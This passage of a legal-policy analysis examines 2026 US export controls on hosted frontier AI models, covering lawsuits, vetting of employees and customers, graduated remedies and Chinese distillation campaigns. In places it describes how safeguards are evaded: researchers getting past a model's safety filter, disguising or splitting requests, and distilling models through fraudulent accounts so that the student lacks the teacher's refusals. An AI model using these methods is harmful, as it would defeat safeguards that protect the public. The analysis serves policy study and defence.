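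Commerce could stay within the EAR and create a new control number. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category, once the government has identified the technical parameters that concern it. With a published entry, every developer could see which capabilities required a license, and Commerce could no longer restrict one company's model while leaving a comparable one unrestricted. Officials would also have to describe the item, which Lutnick failed to do in his letter.

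But a control number determines which items need a license, not what counts as an export. If Commerce listed Mythos 5 under 0Y521, sending its weights to London would require a license, but a customer in London could still argue that querying it was not an export. To rule out that argument, Commerce would also have to change the definition of "export" or "release", and a court might find that ECRA did not allow the change. Congress has arguably accepted BIS's practice of treating disclosures inside the United States as exports, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, but that practice still depends on a release of technology.

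Only Congress can remove that doubt. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein read the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS needed more authority over remote access. The bill has not passed, so it is limited evidence of what existing law means, but it makes it harder for the government to claim its authority was obvious.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known lawsuit against the order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026. Lutnick was among the defendants, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic was not a party and, when reporters asked about the suit, thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

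Legion had used Fable 5 to build and operate its platform, and some of its software developers were Canadians working in Canada. It said that losing the model caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, because a company that fell behind in such a fast-moving field could not catch up. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against its enforcement.

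Legion claimed that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The ECRA claim was central to the dispute. The IEEPA arguments were less directly relevant because that statute was not one of the letter's two substantive grounds, though they would have anticipated the government trying to fall back on it.

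The government could have argued that Anthropic caused Legion's loss by switching the model off for everyone, including Americans whom the order did not cover. That argument was weaker because Legion's Canadian developers would have lost access even if Anthropic had blocked only foreign persons.

The limits on the court's power to review the order were a bigger difficulty. ECRA exempts actions taken under it from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. A claim that using a hosted model is not an export has some chance under that standard, much more than a claim that Commerce explained its order badly.

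No court appears to have ruled on the merits of this dispute. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, as *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7.

If Legion had continued, the government would almost certainly have argued that the case was moot. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and Legion already had what it had asked the court for. Courts make exceptions when a defendant stops the challenged conduct but could easily resume it, or when the conduct is likely to recur and ends too quickly for a court to review. The license requirement lasted 18 days, and Kessler later told Congress that BIS still had tools to limit the spread of models. But to use the second exception, Legion would have needed to show a reasonable expectation that it would be affected again.

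Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told reporters that the company sued because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI. By dropping the suit, Legion left the legal question for the next affected customer or developer. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may be reluctant to bring such a case.

A later case involving Anthropic suggests that judges might give the government considerable latitude. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. But that case concerned government purchasing under a different statute. Judges may defer to officials on whether a model is dangerous and still decide for themselves what "export"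 means.

### What the November 2026 rule adds

BIS's November rule on remote access to chips gives the government's position some new support. Even without a new statute, BIS no longer accepts that remote use is always outside export controls. Under the rule, a change in who uses a foreign data center's computing power may also be a transfer that needs a license. BIS calls the rule's control "a logical extension of existing controls", in a passage The Vanguard USA quotes from TechCrunch. Defenders of the June order could later make the same claim about hosted models.

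But the order went further than the restrictions described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Those restrictions cover exports, reexports and transfers to overseas data centers, whereas the order covered a model even when it ran on a server in Virginia. BIS also described its restrictions as "new", which makes it harder to argue that the EAR had always covered remote use.

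WilmerHale's doubts about BIS's authority for the November rule apply more strongly to the June order. If BIS's authority is uncertain when a controlled chip has been exported, it is more uncertain when the provider keeps both the chips and the model in the United States. WilmerHale represents Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, however, and Anthropic has an interest in a narrow reading of export law.

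The rule also weakens the government's position by removing 4E091, the control number for model weights, as Holland & Knight notes. BIS did not replace it with an entry for dangerous models or state that hosted access to a model is a release, even though the June order had raised the question five months earlier.

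## Vetting employees and customers instead of excluding nationalities

Even if an AI company won the argument about hosted access, it would still have a deemed-export problem with its foreign staff. Customers receive only the model's answers, but employees may be able to copy the weights, read the source code and use unreleased models that have fewer safeguards than the public ones. The June 2026 order treated employees and customers alike. The main alternative to excluding nationalities is to vet people by what they can access and whom they might be working for.

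### Foreign staff at the laboratories

Nobody has published a count of the employees a nationality ban would affect. Just Security cites CSET's finding that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites data from MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker showing that 38 percent of AI researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

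These figures overstate the number of foreign persons in the legal sense. A researcher from Shanghai who has a green card is not a foreign person, and neither is an American who studied at Oxford. Many foreign-born engineers are naturalized citizens or permanent residents, so a high foreign-born share doesn't establish that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of a laboratory's engineers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) draw that conclusion in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, where they put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories as high as 70 percent. The affected share is probably large, but Just Security notes that company-level figures are not public.

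According to Just Security, The Information reported that administration officials had floated barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June 2 executive order. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), also citing The Information, says that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, spoke to staff about hiring the weekend after the Anthropic letter. He told them the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

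The case for a nationality ban rests on the risk of espionage. An insider who copies the weights has the whole model and can run it without the company's filters. A foreign government can offer its citizens money or a career at home, or threaten their relatives. Excluding those citizens leaves the government fewer employees to pressure.

But a ban also removes people who build and secure the models, and some of them would take what they know to a competitor abroad. China recruits foreign-trained researchers through programs such as Qiming and, according to Just Security, has targeted top researchers with no ties to China. A nationality ban would not stop a laboratory's American or Canadian employees from accepting such an offer.

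The espionage argument is therefore a poor justification for excluding every foreigner. It is a better argument for banning Chinese nationals, but China is the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers.

### How a technology control plan works

Defense contractors, chipmakers and research universities have long employed foreigners near controlled technology. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures for deciding who may see controlled information and recording who has seen it. In its guidance, BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

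Suppose a machine-tool company hires an engineer from India on a temporary visa. The company classifies its drawings and finds that forty of them need an export license for India. It then screens her, confirming her citizenship and residency and checking her name against government lists of restricted parties. After that, it gives her access to most of its files, but not to the folder with the forty drawings, and her badge doesn't unlock the room where colleagues build the controlled machines. The server logs everyone who opens the folder, and periodic audits compare the log with the list of people allowed to open it.

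If she later needs one of the forty drawings, the company applies for a license and doesn't let her see the drawing until BIS decides. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the person might pass the technology on. BIS can make the plan's safeguards a condition of approval.

An AI laboratory can treat its weights and source code much as the company treats its drawings. But nobody can classify the model's answers before the model writes them, so the laboratory has to estimate what answers an employee's work is likely to produce. Someone who uses an internal model to fix payroll software will rarely see controlled information, but a tester who asks it about nerve agents might see some on the first day.

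Just Security also recommends logging what employees type and what the model replies, because a record of opened files would miss information the model generated on demand. The log discourages misuse and helps the laboratory find violations. But unlike a locked folder, it can't prevent a release, and by the time it reveals one, the laboratory may already owe a penalty. The laboratory can then use the log to support a voluntary disclosure to the agency. The log will also contain the controlled answers, so the laboratory has to be careful about which employees audit it.

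### Vetting by role

The Law Reform Institute's proposal in Just Security scales vetting to the harm an employee could do. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and screening against restricted-party lists. Those who query unreleased models or run biological, chemical or cyber tests would also face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something like a security-clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks, and attention to foreign influence and financial problems.

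The institute borrows its review of contacts from section 126.18 of the ITAR. Under that section, nationality alone does not prohibit access to defense articles. The section permits certain transfers if an organization screens employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, including regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. It applies to foreign organizations that already hold American defense items, so a laboratory in California could copy its screening questions but could not use it to avoid a license.

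Reviewing people's contacts is fairer than banning a nationality, though it may produce similar results. If reviewers disqualified people for regular contact with Chinese nationals or regular travel to China, they would exclude nearly everyone with family there, including a Chinese researcher who phones her parents every week and flies home each winter. To avoid this, they would have to look for something more specific, such as unexplained payments or contact with a military institute, which a private employer can seldom investigate.

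The government could help companies vet their employees. In June 2026, about a week before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure advanced AI. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help these partnerships "may include".

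That wording is a modest basis for a vetting program. It doesn't mention foreign employees, require laboratories to take part, or require the agencies to vet anyone. The memorandum isn't addressed to the Commerce Department, which issues deemed-export licenses through BIS. An employee could therefore pass an intelligence agency check and still need a BIS license.

Government help might, however, solve a problem with state privacy law. Most frontier laboratories have their headquarters in California. Under that state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the scope of the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign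 influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate.

Under the institute's proposal, the government could withhold sensitive findings and give the laboratory only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state procedures for a small set of sensitive jobs. Either change would protect investigators' sources, but an employee who loses access because of mistaken identity or an old rumor might never learn what to correct. A secret recommendation would be easier to defend if another official reviewed it and the employee could submit evidence.

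Vetting does not replace a required license. Some EAR exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

### What employers may not do

The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to discriminate in hiring by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently received green cards. Export law does not count any of these people as foreign persons. A laboratory that advertises a job for "US citizens only" because of the EAR may therefore break the law needlessly, since it could show a refugee or a green card holder the same controlled files. The act allows such a restriction when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, but the deemed-export rule does not require a company to hire only citizens.

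People on temporary visas don't have that protection, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by national origin, covers them as well as citizens. A laboratory may withhold a controlled file from a Chinese citizen on a visa if the license requirement depends on her citizenship, but it would have a much weaker legal defense for refusing to hire a naturalized American because he was born in Shanghai.

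Employers can break anti-discrimination rules while trying to comply with export law. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks discriminated against green card holders by requiring them to show unexpired foreign passports.

The safest course is for a laboratory to ask everyone in a given role the same questions and to keep export checks separate from hiring decisions. Questioning everyone would also make the vetting more useful, because an American with access to the weights can sell them too. Questions about relatives abroad would still affect immigrants more, so the laboratory would need to show that the answers mattered for the job.

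### Three ways to limit customers' access

A provider cannot review the travel and finances of millions of customers. It can limit a release to organizations it trusts, withhold a model's most dangerous functions from the public, or check who its customers are and who owns them.

OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to trusted organizations in June 2026. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government vetted these organizations and OpenAI accepted the arrangement under pressure from the Trump administration. The company objected to making government vetting the "long-term default". By mid-July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that the administration dictated which companies could have new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

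This method screens organizations, which works well for a bank with a large security department and a reputation to protect. But it wrongly excludes small companies, independent researchers and foreign hospitals that have done nothing suspicious but are unknown to officials. It can also admit a dishonest employee of a trusted company, or a hacker who has stolen that employee's password. Another difficulty arose in Project Glasswing, where Anthropic had accepted the Korean carrier SK Telecom as a partner before American officials objected to its alleged Chinese ties.

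The choice of partners also has commercial effects, because a company on the list can sell services built on the new model while its competitors wait. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those left out. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but RUSI points out that a published statute sets out its powers, whereas the June 2 executive order relies on a classified threshold.

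OpenAI limited particular functions when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios reported that the company would give the model's full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A lawyer in Toronto can use such a model for contracts without proving her nationality, and she faces the same restrictions on getting a working exploit as an American does.

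A function limit screens the request, so it refuses honest defenders who ask the same questions as attackers and answers attackers who disguise a request or split it into harmless-looking parts. It works only as well as the filter that enforces it, and the government's complaint about Fable 5 was that Amazon's researchers had got past such a filter.

Providers can check a customer's identity and ownership directly. According to HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the June dispute to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. A passport check would stop a Russian citizen who uses his own name but not an officer with a borrowed American identity, and it would wrongly exclude a Russian dissident in Berlin. It also requires the provider to store documents that hackers would like to steal.

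An ownership check is meant to identify who controls the customer's company. Since October 2023, BIS's rules on advanced chips have taken into account where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. This test covers both an openly registered subsidiary of a Chinese weapons maker and the Singapore office of a Chinese shampoo company, but it misses a front company whose real owner isn't named in any document.

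A provider can combine these methods by offering the ordinary model widely, checking identity for more sensitive work, and investigating who owns a company before letting it develop exploits with the model. Honest customers would then give up privacy only when they wanted a more dangerous tool.

### State-backed users and nationality

Defenders of nationality limits can reply that state-backed actors are the main concern, and that citizenship is the most practical sign of which state might be behind a user. This argument fits the risk of military-intelligence use in Lutnick's letter and the suspicions about Chinese access that Albergotti reported. An intelligence service can pay people to keep trying after a filter refuses them, when an ordinary criminal may give up.

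That reply is stronger for employees than for customers. An employer knows an engineer's citizenship, and a government may have power over her if her family lives under its control. A customer's claimed nationality is much weaker evidence, because a state-backed hacker can use a false identity or an American intermediary.

The reply also justifies limits only on nationals of hostile states, whereas the June order applied equally to Canadians, Koreans and Britons.

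### Allies and Chinese alternatives

The order gave allied governments a new reason to want models that Washington cannot switch off. RUSI describes a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a British industry group, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Such projects take more than a few days to prepare, so the order cannot have been their only cause, but it gave their supporters a real example of what they had warned about. RUSI reports that European leaders met Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian that month but did not discuss the directive.

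Companies can adopt another developer's model more quickly than they can build their own. HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their contracts and prepare for the sudden loss of AI tools they depend on, and a downloadable Chinese model is an obvious backup. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, promoting it as something any enterprise could run on its own hardware. Japan's Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

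Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, and that by 2026 they accounted for about 61 percent of usage among the top models. This is good evidence of demand for Chinese models but weak evidence of the order's effect, because much of the period came before the order. Price is probably a larger cause. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that US companies are also turning to Chinese open models because they are cheaper and nearly as good. Most of those companies would pass a nationality test.

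Customers who switch to a Chinese model may face restrictions from Beijing. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China was considering limits on overseas access to its most advanced models. According to The Straits Times' summary of the report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about new export limits and tougher penalties for technology theft. Worries about American models such as Mythos had made officials more interested in protecting Chinese ones.

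On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the same number BIS had used in 4E091. The Chinese commerce ministry cited attacks on critical infrastructure and defense industries, a concern about misuse similar to Lutnick's.

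Unlike the June order, the Chinese draft does not restrict hosted access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but excludes access through programming interfaces. A Brazilian company could therefore query a covered model running in China without export approval, but the Chinese developer might need a license to install that model on the company's servers in São Paulo. The draft makes explicit the distinction between service and technology that American lawyers had to infer from BIS's old cloud opinions.

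The effect on open-weight models is less certain. According to the October article in The Straits Times, the controls would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licenses. Customers who have already downloaded a model would keep it, but they might not get the next one.

A registration system took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register certain transfers of the listed technologies, including licenses to foreign companies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22. Their quick registration suggests Beijing does not intend to stop open releases altogether, though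 registering a model is easier than getting a license for one.

### Rasser's graduated remedies

Vetting determines who may use a model, but officials also need a way to respond when a safeguard fails. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes four levels of response. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would patch the model and monitor its use. If the model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the government could require narrower access and more logging. If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the response would be temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes. Only an acute national security threat would justify an emergency order.

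Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create an independent agency to choose among these responses, with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat after release, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary remedy. It would have to give the developer a written determination within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

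According to Anthropic, the June problem was a narrow jailbreak that called for a patch, while according to Sacks it was a dangerous capability behind a broken safeguard, which would have justified temporary restrictions. The levels do not settle that disagreement, but an evaluator using them would have had specific questions to answer, starting with whether other models could produce the same exploit code. If the review had begun when Lutnick's letter arrived, an answer would have been due on the evening of Monday, June 15.

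The proposal depends on an agency that can do such work over a weekend. Rasser says CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, while an adequately equipped center would cost about $84 million a year by one estimate. Even a well-funded agency might not be faster than negotiation, since the June order lasted 18 days and Rasser's agency would have 30 days to explain its decision in writing. Customers would benefit mainly from a narrower temporary remedy, which could have kept Fable 5 online while the agency finished its review.

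## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Filters, licenses and emergency orders target answers or users that someone has reason to consider dangerous. But a foreign developer can collect millions of harmless answers about spreadsheets, contracts and programming errors, and train its own model on them. This may make its model much more capable, even if no single answer would have needed a license.

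### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer sends a large set of tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the replies. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar replies to the same tasks. If the replies show how the teacher worked through a problem, the student can learn the method as well as the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission.

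Training a model on another model's answers, called distillation, usually produces a weaker model than the original, whereas copying the weights gives a thief the original itself. The distiller also needs a reasonably good model to start with and enough chips to train it further.

The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. Some are separate filters that stay on the provider's servers. The provider also trains the teacher to refuse certain requests, but the student learns to do this only if its developer includes refusals in the training data.

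Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) makes the more worrying claim that, in the company's own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected answers contained little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to the student model picking up general reasoning, which it can apply to whatever else it has learned. That is plausible, but the report does not give the size of the effect, and the student would still need to have learned the biology somewhere.

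### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that used more than 25,000 accounts, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The September report covered seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the other three as Zhipu (which operates abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime.

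| Developer | Period | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | reported in February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | reported in February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| Zhipu | June to July | over 3.4 million |
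| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they should not be added together.

For comparison, DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes distilling R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 training samples. The July traffic that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek averaged about 864,000 exchanges a day. But a raw exchange is less useful than a selected training sample, and some exchanges may not have been used for training. Alibaba also used Claude to build its development tools, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it relayed, so the number saved is unclear. Still, Anthropic says it achieved significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

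Anthropic based its February attributions on internet addresses, account data and technical infrastructure, and in some cases on what other companies had seen. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot data to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its product schedule, and the company moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The evidence is detailed, but outsiders cannot check it because the underlying records are private.

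OpenAI made a similar accusation in a letter to the House Select Committee on China, which Mahmood (2026) dates to February 12. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain answers from American models for distillation. OpenAI also described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026).

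DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the letter. In October, Z.ai did not immediately answer questions about Anthropic's claims. The Chinese government rejected the American allegations and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

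The September report also described a more direct security problem, in which Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and showed those customers the replies. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analyzing camera footage of a particular person. Another was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Defense Ministry. The June order was supposed to keep such users away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Anthropic's Opus models, which the order did not cover.

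### How much of China's progress it explains

Anthropic said in February that these laboratories' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China made a similar finding about "much of" China's apparent progress.

*From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), a Law Reform Institute article in Just Security, is more cautious, although it favors penalties for the laboratories. It infers from the scale and persistence of the campaigns that the answers were valuable, but finds that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. It also notes that the debate has relied on disclosures by the companies whose models the laboratories allegedly copied. Those companies compete with the Chinese developers, and Anthropic supports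 the chip controls that Chinese progress seems to undermine.

A proper measurement would compare two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with the collected answers and one without. Only the Chinese developer could easily make this comparison, and it has little reason to publish the result.

Zhipu's progress in hacking shows why the question is hard to settle. The House report says an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. If so, the gap in exploit development that CAISI and AISI measured in July had narrowed quickly. Yet Anthropic had seen no attempt to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were not available to the public. According to Infobae, Zhipu first tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, found its defenses too strong, and then turned to the older Opus 4.6. Zhipu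 may have gained general reasoning from Opus and applied it to hacking, as Anthropic's theory would predict, or its own engineers may have developed most of the hacking ability themselves.

Anthropic's new defenses may provide better evidence of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. In October the company said the defenses had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers obtained, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* in The Straits Times. If that figure is right and distillation was the main source of Chinese progress, the next Chinese models should improve more slowly. The test is imperfect because Chinese developers still have the answers they collected earlier and may get others elsewhere.

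### When the answers would become an export

The government could have cited distillation to defend the June order's treatment of access as a release. But it would then have had to identify the point at which a series of uncontrolled answers becomes a transfer of controlled technology.

Suppose a Brazilian start-up asks an American model 800,000 questions about accounting and programming over a year, then trains its own model on the answers. The first answer plainly does not export the American model, and it is hard to see why the 800,000th would. The EAR do not appear to set a number of answers at which the model counts as exported.

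BIS could write a cumulative limit on answers, as it has used cumulative thresholds before, such as the 10^26 training operations in 4E091 and the total computing power in the November rule. But answers are harder to measure than computing power, because a thousand well-chosen answers may improve a student model more than a million repetitive ones. A limit for each user would also be hard to set, because the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary office worker might reach in a few months. The start-up could also buy a third of its answers from each of three American companies, none of which would know about its purchases from the others.

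The asker's purpose might be a better test than the number of answers. Under that test, the first question would be part of an export if the start-up already planned to train on the replies. But civil liability for exports is strict, so the American company could owe a penalty because of a plan it had no way of knowing about. BIS's rule on causing a release through someone else's access information might shift responsibility to the start-up, but it applies only if the answers release technology.

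BIS could instead say that the export happened when the student acquired the teacher's abilities. By then the answers might be months old, and the training would have taken place on computers in Brazil. The student's weights would be a new foreign-made item. The United States claims jurisdiction over some foreign products of American technology, but BIS would again have to show that the answers counted as technology.

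Existing law comes closest to a threshold when the recipient is on the Entity List. BIS usually requires a license to send a listed company any item subject to the EAR, including low-level technology that almost anyone else could receive without one. Zhipu is on the list, so a single unpublished technical answer to it might need a license, and the government would not have to show how answers add up to a model. But the apparent violator would be Anthropic, because it answered a customer that lied about its identity.

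### Company and government responses

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions it does not serve, including China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates and, like BIS's November rule on chips, does not depend on the nationality of the customer's employees.

The campaigns of May to July 2026 took place despite this ban, because an ownership rule keeps out only customers who are truthful about their owners. The ban still has some legal value, since it makes clear that a customer who hid its ownership had no permission to use the model.

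On April 23, 2026, the White House science office accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. In the same memorandum, NSTM-4, the office promised to share information with AI companies, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, according to Just Security. The memorandum did not declare distillation an export or impose a penalty. The next day, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

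AI companies could also warn one another about the accounts involved, but they worry that sharing this information with competitors might violate antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance confirming that such narrow cooperation is lawful.

Congress has considered penalties for the laboratories themselves. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in April, and the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), known as the BLADE Act, define a "model extraction attack" in nearly the same way. The term means taking a closed model's capabilities without authorization to build or improve another model, by getting around access controls, using false credentials or violating the owner's terms. Officials could infer this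 purpose from the volume and timing of the questions, their focus on particular abilities, and coordination among accounts.

Neither definition sets a minimum number of answers or depends on whether an export occurred. The bills thus avoid the threshold problem and put the blame on the company that copies the model. But because the definitions depend on the provider's consent, exchanges would not count as an attack if an American company allowed a foreign laboratory to train on its model's answers, even though the laboratory would gain the same abilities.

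The definitions of who can be penalized also extend beyond China, the focus of the debate. Any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack counts as one "of concern", so a Canadian start-up that trained on Claude's answers in breach of its contract could qualify. The BLADE Act, however, counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, so a Chinese researcher working in California would not be a foreign person under the Act, but would be under the deemed-export rule.

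The House bill as introduced would have officials vote on adding a company to the Entity List, but only for attacks after the government had completed its first assessment. A company that stopped before then could avoid the vote, but the President could still choose to sanction it. The BLADE Act would require both an Entity List designation and sanctions, including for earlier attacks, unless the President certified that a waiver was in the national interest.

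Just Security prefers discretionary sanctions because officials can offer to withhold them if a laboratory stops copying models. They would also be easier to adjust to limit disruption to American businesses. Sanctions could disrupt payments, hosting and licensing for US firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and the House report found that many firms use such models.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of its bill 43–0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, filed similar language as an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026). In October, lawmakers from both parties proposed a milder bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance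 for distillation attacks*, 2026). None of these bills appears to have become law. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip-control bills to the annual defense bill, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* mentions no distillation measure among them.

Commerce could add laboratories to the Entity List without waiting for Congress. In April, a report by the House Select Committee on China recommended that lawmakers direct Commerce to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, as of mid-October, Commerce had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.
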